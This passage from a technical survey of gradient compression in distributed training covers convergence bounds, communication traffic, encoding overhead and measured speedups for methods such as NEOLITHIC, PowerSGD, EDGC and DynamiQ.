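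NEOLITHIC combines error feedback with R rounds of compressed communication per update. To use the extra rounds well, each worker averages R mini-batch gradients before every update. If data heterogeneity is bounded, NEOLITHIC's convergence rate matches the lower bound for compressed methods up to logarithmic factors, even when the server also compresses the messages it sends back.

The theorem requires R to be at least (ln 8)/δ rounds, which is 208 for δ = 0.01. Top-k at a density of 1% sends every entry within 100 rounds, so in this case the nearly optimal algorithm is ordinary SGD with very large batches and complete gradients.

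The traffic formula leads to the same conclusion. By the lower bound, reaching an expected squared gradient of ε takes at least about FLσ²/(nε²) + FL/(δε) rounds. If each message contains δd of the gradient's d entries, a worker sends

d × (δFLσ²/(nε²) + FL/ε)

entries in total. Compression reduces only the noise term. An uncompressed run with batches 1/δ times as large would send the same number of entries and compute the same number of mini-batch gradients. In the worst case, compression therefore saves no more traffic than larger batches do.

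*Distributed Online Convex Optimization with Compressed Communication* (Yang, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves matching upper and lower bounds for convex losses that can change every round. The method spreads the repeated compression over several updates, so it needs only one exchange per round. The number of rounds needed for a given average error grows as 1/δ, which cancels the saving from shorter messages.

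In their experiments, Huang and colleagues used far fewer repetitions than their theorem requires. With eight workers and a density of 5%, ResNet-18 reached 94.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 using NEOLITHIC at R = 2. Classic error feedback came close at 94.4%, despite its much weaker guarantee, and training without compression reached 94.0%. At R = 5, NEOLITHIC's accuracy fell to 91.5%, possibly because larger effective batches hurt performance on new images.

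### When unbiased compression reduces traffic

He et al. analyze unbiased compression for convex losses with exact gradients. If a compressor is known only to be unbiased with error limit ω, the number of rounds grows in proportion to 1 + ω in the worst case. Each message needs at least on the order of d/(1 + ω) bits, so compression doesn't reduce the total number of bits sent.

Total traffic can fall if the workers' compression errors are independent and so partly cancel. Let κ = L/μ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. For strongly convex losses, the best possible number of rounds is then of the order of

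ω + (1 + ω/√n)√κ,

up to logarithmic factors, compared with √κ without compression. Take 64 workers, κ = 10,000 and unbiased Rand-k at 1% density, so that ω = 99. The formula gives about 1,440 instead of 100, or 14 times as many rounds. Messages are 100 times shorter, so total traffic falls by a factor of about seven. The largest possible saving is of the order of √min(n, κ), which is 8 here.

He and colleagues confirmed the difference on a quadratic loss, where independent random positions reduced traffic but shared ones did not. However, independent positions differ between messages, so the messages grow when the network adds them up along the way.

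### Gathering messages instead of adding them

Top-k has this problem too. If 100 workers each chose 1% of the entries independently at random, their sum would have nonzero values in 63% of positions. Most implementations therefore use an all-gather, in which every worker receives all the other workers' messages and adds them up itself.

Han, Vargaftik and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Throughput and Compression Ratios*, describe the usual format as a 16-bit value and a 32-bit position for each entry sent. If 1% of entries are sent, each message takes 0.48 bits per entry of the full gradient, so each of n workers receives 0.48(n − 1) bits per entry from the others. In a ring all-reduce of uncompressed 16-bit gradients, each worker receives 32(n − 1)/n bits per entry. The two are equal at n = 32/0.48 ≈ 66.7, so the compressed method causes more traffic with 67 or more workers, and 15 times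 as much with 1,000.

With more compact messages, the compressed method can save traffic with more workers. At 1% density, an ideal code needs about 8 bits per position, so with 2-bit values the method would save traffic up to about 317 workers.

Workers can also agree on which entries to send. In a variant of Top-k that Han and colleagues proposed in 2024, workers divide the gradient into chunks and use a short all-reduce to add up each chunk's squared norms across workers. They then run an ordinary all-reduce on the chunks with the largest totals. This works because large entries tend to be close together. In a test on the language model BERT at 2 bits per entry, the relative squared error was 0.14, and 0.30 when the researchers shuffled the entries first.

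Having all workers send entries from the same positions also prevents Top-k from reversing the average gradient, because the average of what they send exactly matches part of that gradient. Training can still stall if the workers' values at those positions cancel out.

*An All-Reduce Compatible Top-K Compressor for Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning* (2025) reports that its compressor reduced the time per step from 3.09 to 1.21 seconds for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on four GPUs. Smaller models gained little because compression time offset most of the saving.

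### Encoding time and overlap

Compression takes time on the same processors that compute the gradient. Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Utility of Gradient Compression in Distributed Training Systems*, measured this time for ResNet-50, whose backward pass takes about 122 milliseconds. Encoding and decoding took 16 milliseconds for sign compression, 45 for PowerSGD at rank 4 and 103 for Top-k at 1% density. Lowering Top-k's density to 0.1% didn't make it faster, because selecting the entries takes most of the time.

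Uncompressed training can hide much of its communication by sending each layer's gradient as soon as it is ready. If the gradient is split into k equal buckets, the backward pass and synchronisation together take roughly

max(computing time, time to send k − 1 buckets) + time to send the last bucket.

Overlapping communication with the backward pass reduced the step time of ResNet-50 by up to 46%. Compression benefits less from overlap because encoding competes with the backward pass for the processor. In Agarwal and colleagues' tests, running encoding and the backward pass at the same time was slower than running them one after the other.

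For a model with 70 billion parameters on 64 GPUs, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates 0.69 seconds of communication per step when all eight network ports of each machine work in parallel. If computation takes 1 second and the two don't overlap, communication makes up 41% of the step. With ideal overlap, communication adds almost no time to the step, so compression can save little.

### What system studies measured

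Agarwal and colleagues compared compression with well-optimised uncompressed training in more than 200 configurations, using up to 96 GPUs and a network of about 10 Gbit/s. Compression was faster in only six. ResNet-101 on 96 GPUs took 262 milliseconds per step without compression, 470 with PowerSGD and 1,042 with sign compression, which needs an all-gather. PowerSGD did help with small batches, which leave less computation to overlap with communication. It was 42.5% faster at a batch size of 16 per GPU but 6.3% slower at 64. In a simulation with 64 GPUs, it helped only at network speeds below about 8 Gbit/s.

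These results are five years old, and the largest model was a version of BERT with a 418 MB gradient. They also don't account for any extra steps that compression might require. Han and colleagues argued in 2024 that studies should measure the time needed to reach a given accuracy and compare it with 16-bit communication. None of the eight earlier systems they reviewed had used that baseline, and a 32-bit baseline makes every compressor look twice as effective as a 16-bit one does.

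The gains can be larger for language models. Yi, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-driven Dynamic Gradient Compression for Efficient LLM Training*, trained two GPT-2 models for 230,000 steps. The smaller ran on 32 older V100 GPUs with a 32 Gbit/s network, and the larger on 64 H100 GPUs with 400 Gbit/s. Their method, EDGC, builds on PowerSGD. It leaves at least the first 10% of the run uncompressed and then adjusts the rank as the gradients change:

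| Parameters | Method | Training time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion | No compression | 18.44 days | 17.95 |
| 2.5 billion | PowerSGD | 18.14 days | 22.37 |
| 2.5 billion | Optimus-CC | 18.01 days | 17.97 |
| 2.5 billion | EDGC | 15.74 days | 17.95 |
| 12.1 billion | No compression | 6.88 days | 8.73 |
| 12.1 billion | Optimus-CC | 6.42 days | 8.84 |
| 12.1 billion | EDGC | 5.77 days | 8.87 |

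EDGC needed 0.4% more steps on the smaller model and 2.1% more on the larger one to match the uncompressed perplexity, but still took about 14% less time in both cases. At equal steps, the larger model scored 1.2 to 2.4 points lower with EDGC than without compression on all six benchmarks. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the short training run, but lower scores on every benchmark suggest a small real loss.

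Quantisation avoids the problem of different positions, but every worker in a ring has to decompress the partial sum, add its own gradient and compress the result again. Han and colleagues designed DynamiQ for this repeated compression. It gives blocks with large entries more bits than blocks with small ones, and coordinates random rounding between workers so that their errors tend to cancel. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on eight GPUs with a 100 Gbit/s network. At an average of 5 bits per entry, DynamiQ reached 99% of the 16-bit run's final accuracy in 40.8% less time. Using 3 bits made each step faster still but lowered the final accuracy. The OmniReduce run improved faster than the 16-bit run at first and then stalled.

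Repeated rounding becomes a serious problem at scale. Han and colleagues simulated 8,192 workers with artificial gradients and compared a ring with a butterfly all-reduce, in which partial sums pass through only about 13 stages instead of thousands. The table gives DynamiQ's squared error relative to the squared norm of the exact result:

| Average bits per entry | Ring | Butterfly |
|---|---|---|
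| 5 | 4.76 | 0.034 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.0032 |
| 8.5 | 0.011 | 0.00003 |

At 5 bits, the ring's error is larger than the gradient itself, although the same setting worked well on eight GPUs.

Lossless compression avoids all of these errors. *ZipCCL* (2026) reports that it made training 1.16 times as fast for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-MoE and 1.18 times as fast for Llama3-8B, on up to 64 GPUs. EDGC, which is lossy, had speedups of 1.17 and 1.19. The models and hardware differ, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but a lossy method has to be clearly faster than a lossless one to justify its bias. ZipCCL also compresses traffic other than gradients, such as the activations that mixture-of-experts models send between GPUs.

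### Data centres and the internet

If communication takes a fraction s of each training step, compression saves time only if training needs fewer than 1/(1 − s) times as many steps. This limit assumes a perfect compressor, which eliminates communication and adds no computation time. Yi and colleagues report that communication took 34% of training time at 400 Gbit/s and 87% at 32 Gbit/s, so the limits are 1.5 times as many steps on the fast network and 7.7 times as many on the slow one.

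Training in data centres can therefore tolerate only a small loss of accuracy per step, and there are other ways to save time. Yi and colleagues write that DeepSeek-V3 combines low-precision training with overlapping communication and computation. Some large runs have also used lossy gradient compression. Agarwal and colleagues mention a 12-billion-parameter model whose developers used PowerSGD, but the developers had to split the model across GPUs, and the timing formula above doesn't cover that case.

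Over the internet at 1 Gbit/s, the 37-minute exchange calculated in the first section would take 56 times as long as a local step in the Covenant-72B run, which took about 40 seconds. Few compressors could save enough on their own without slowing training, which is why that run also relied on local steps. A compression method that needed twice as many steps would be useless in most data centres, but over the internet it would still finish many times sooner than exact training.
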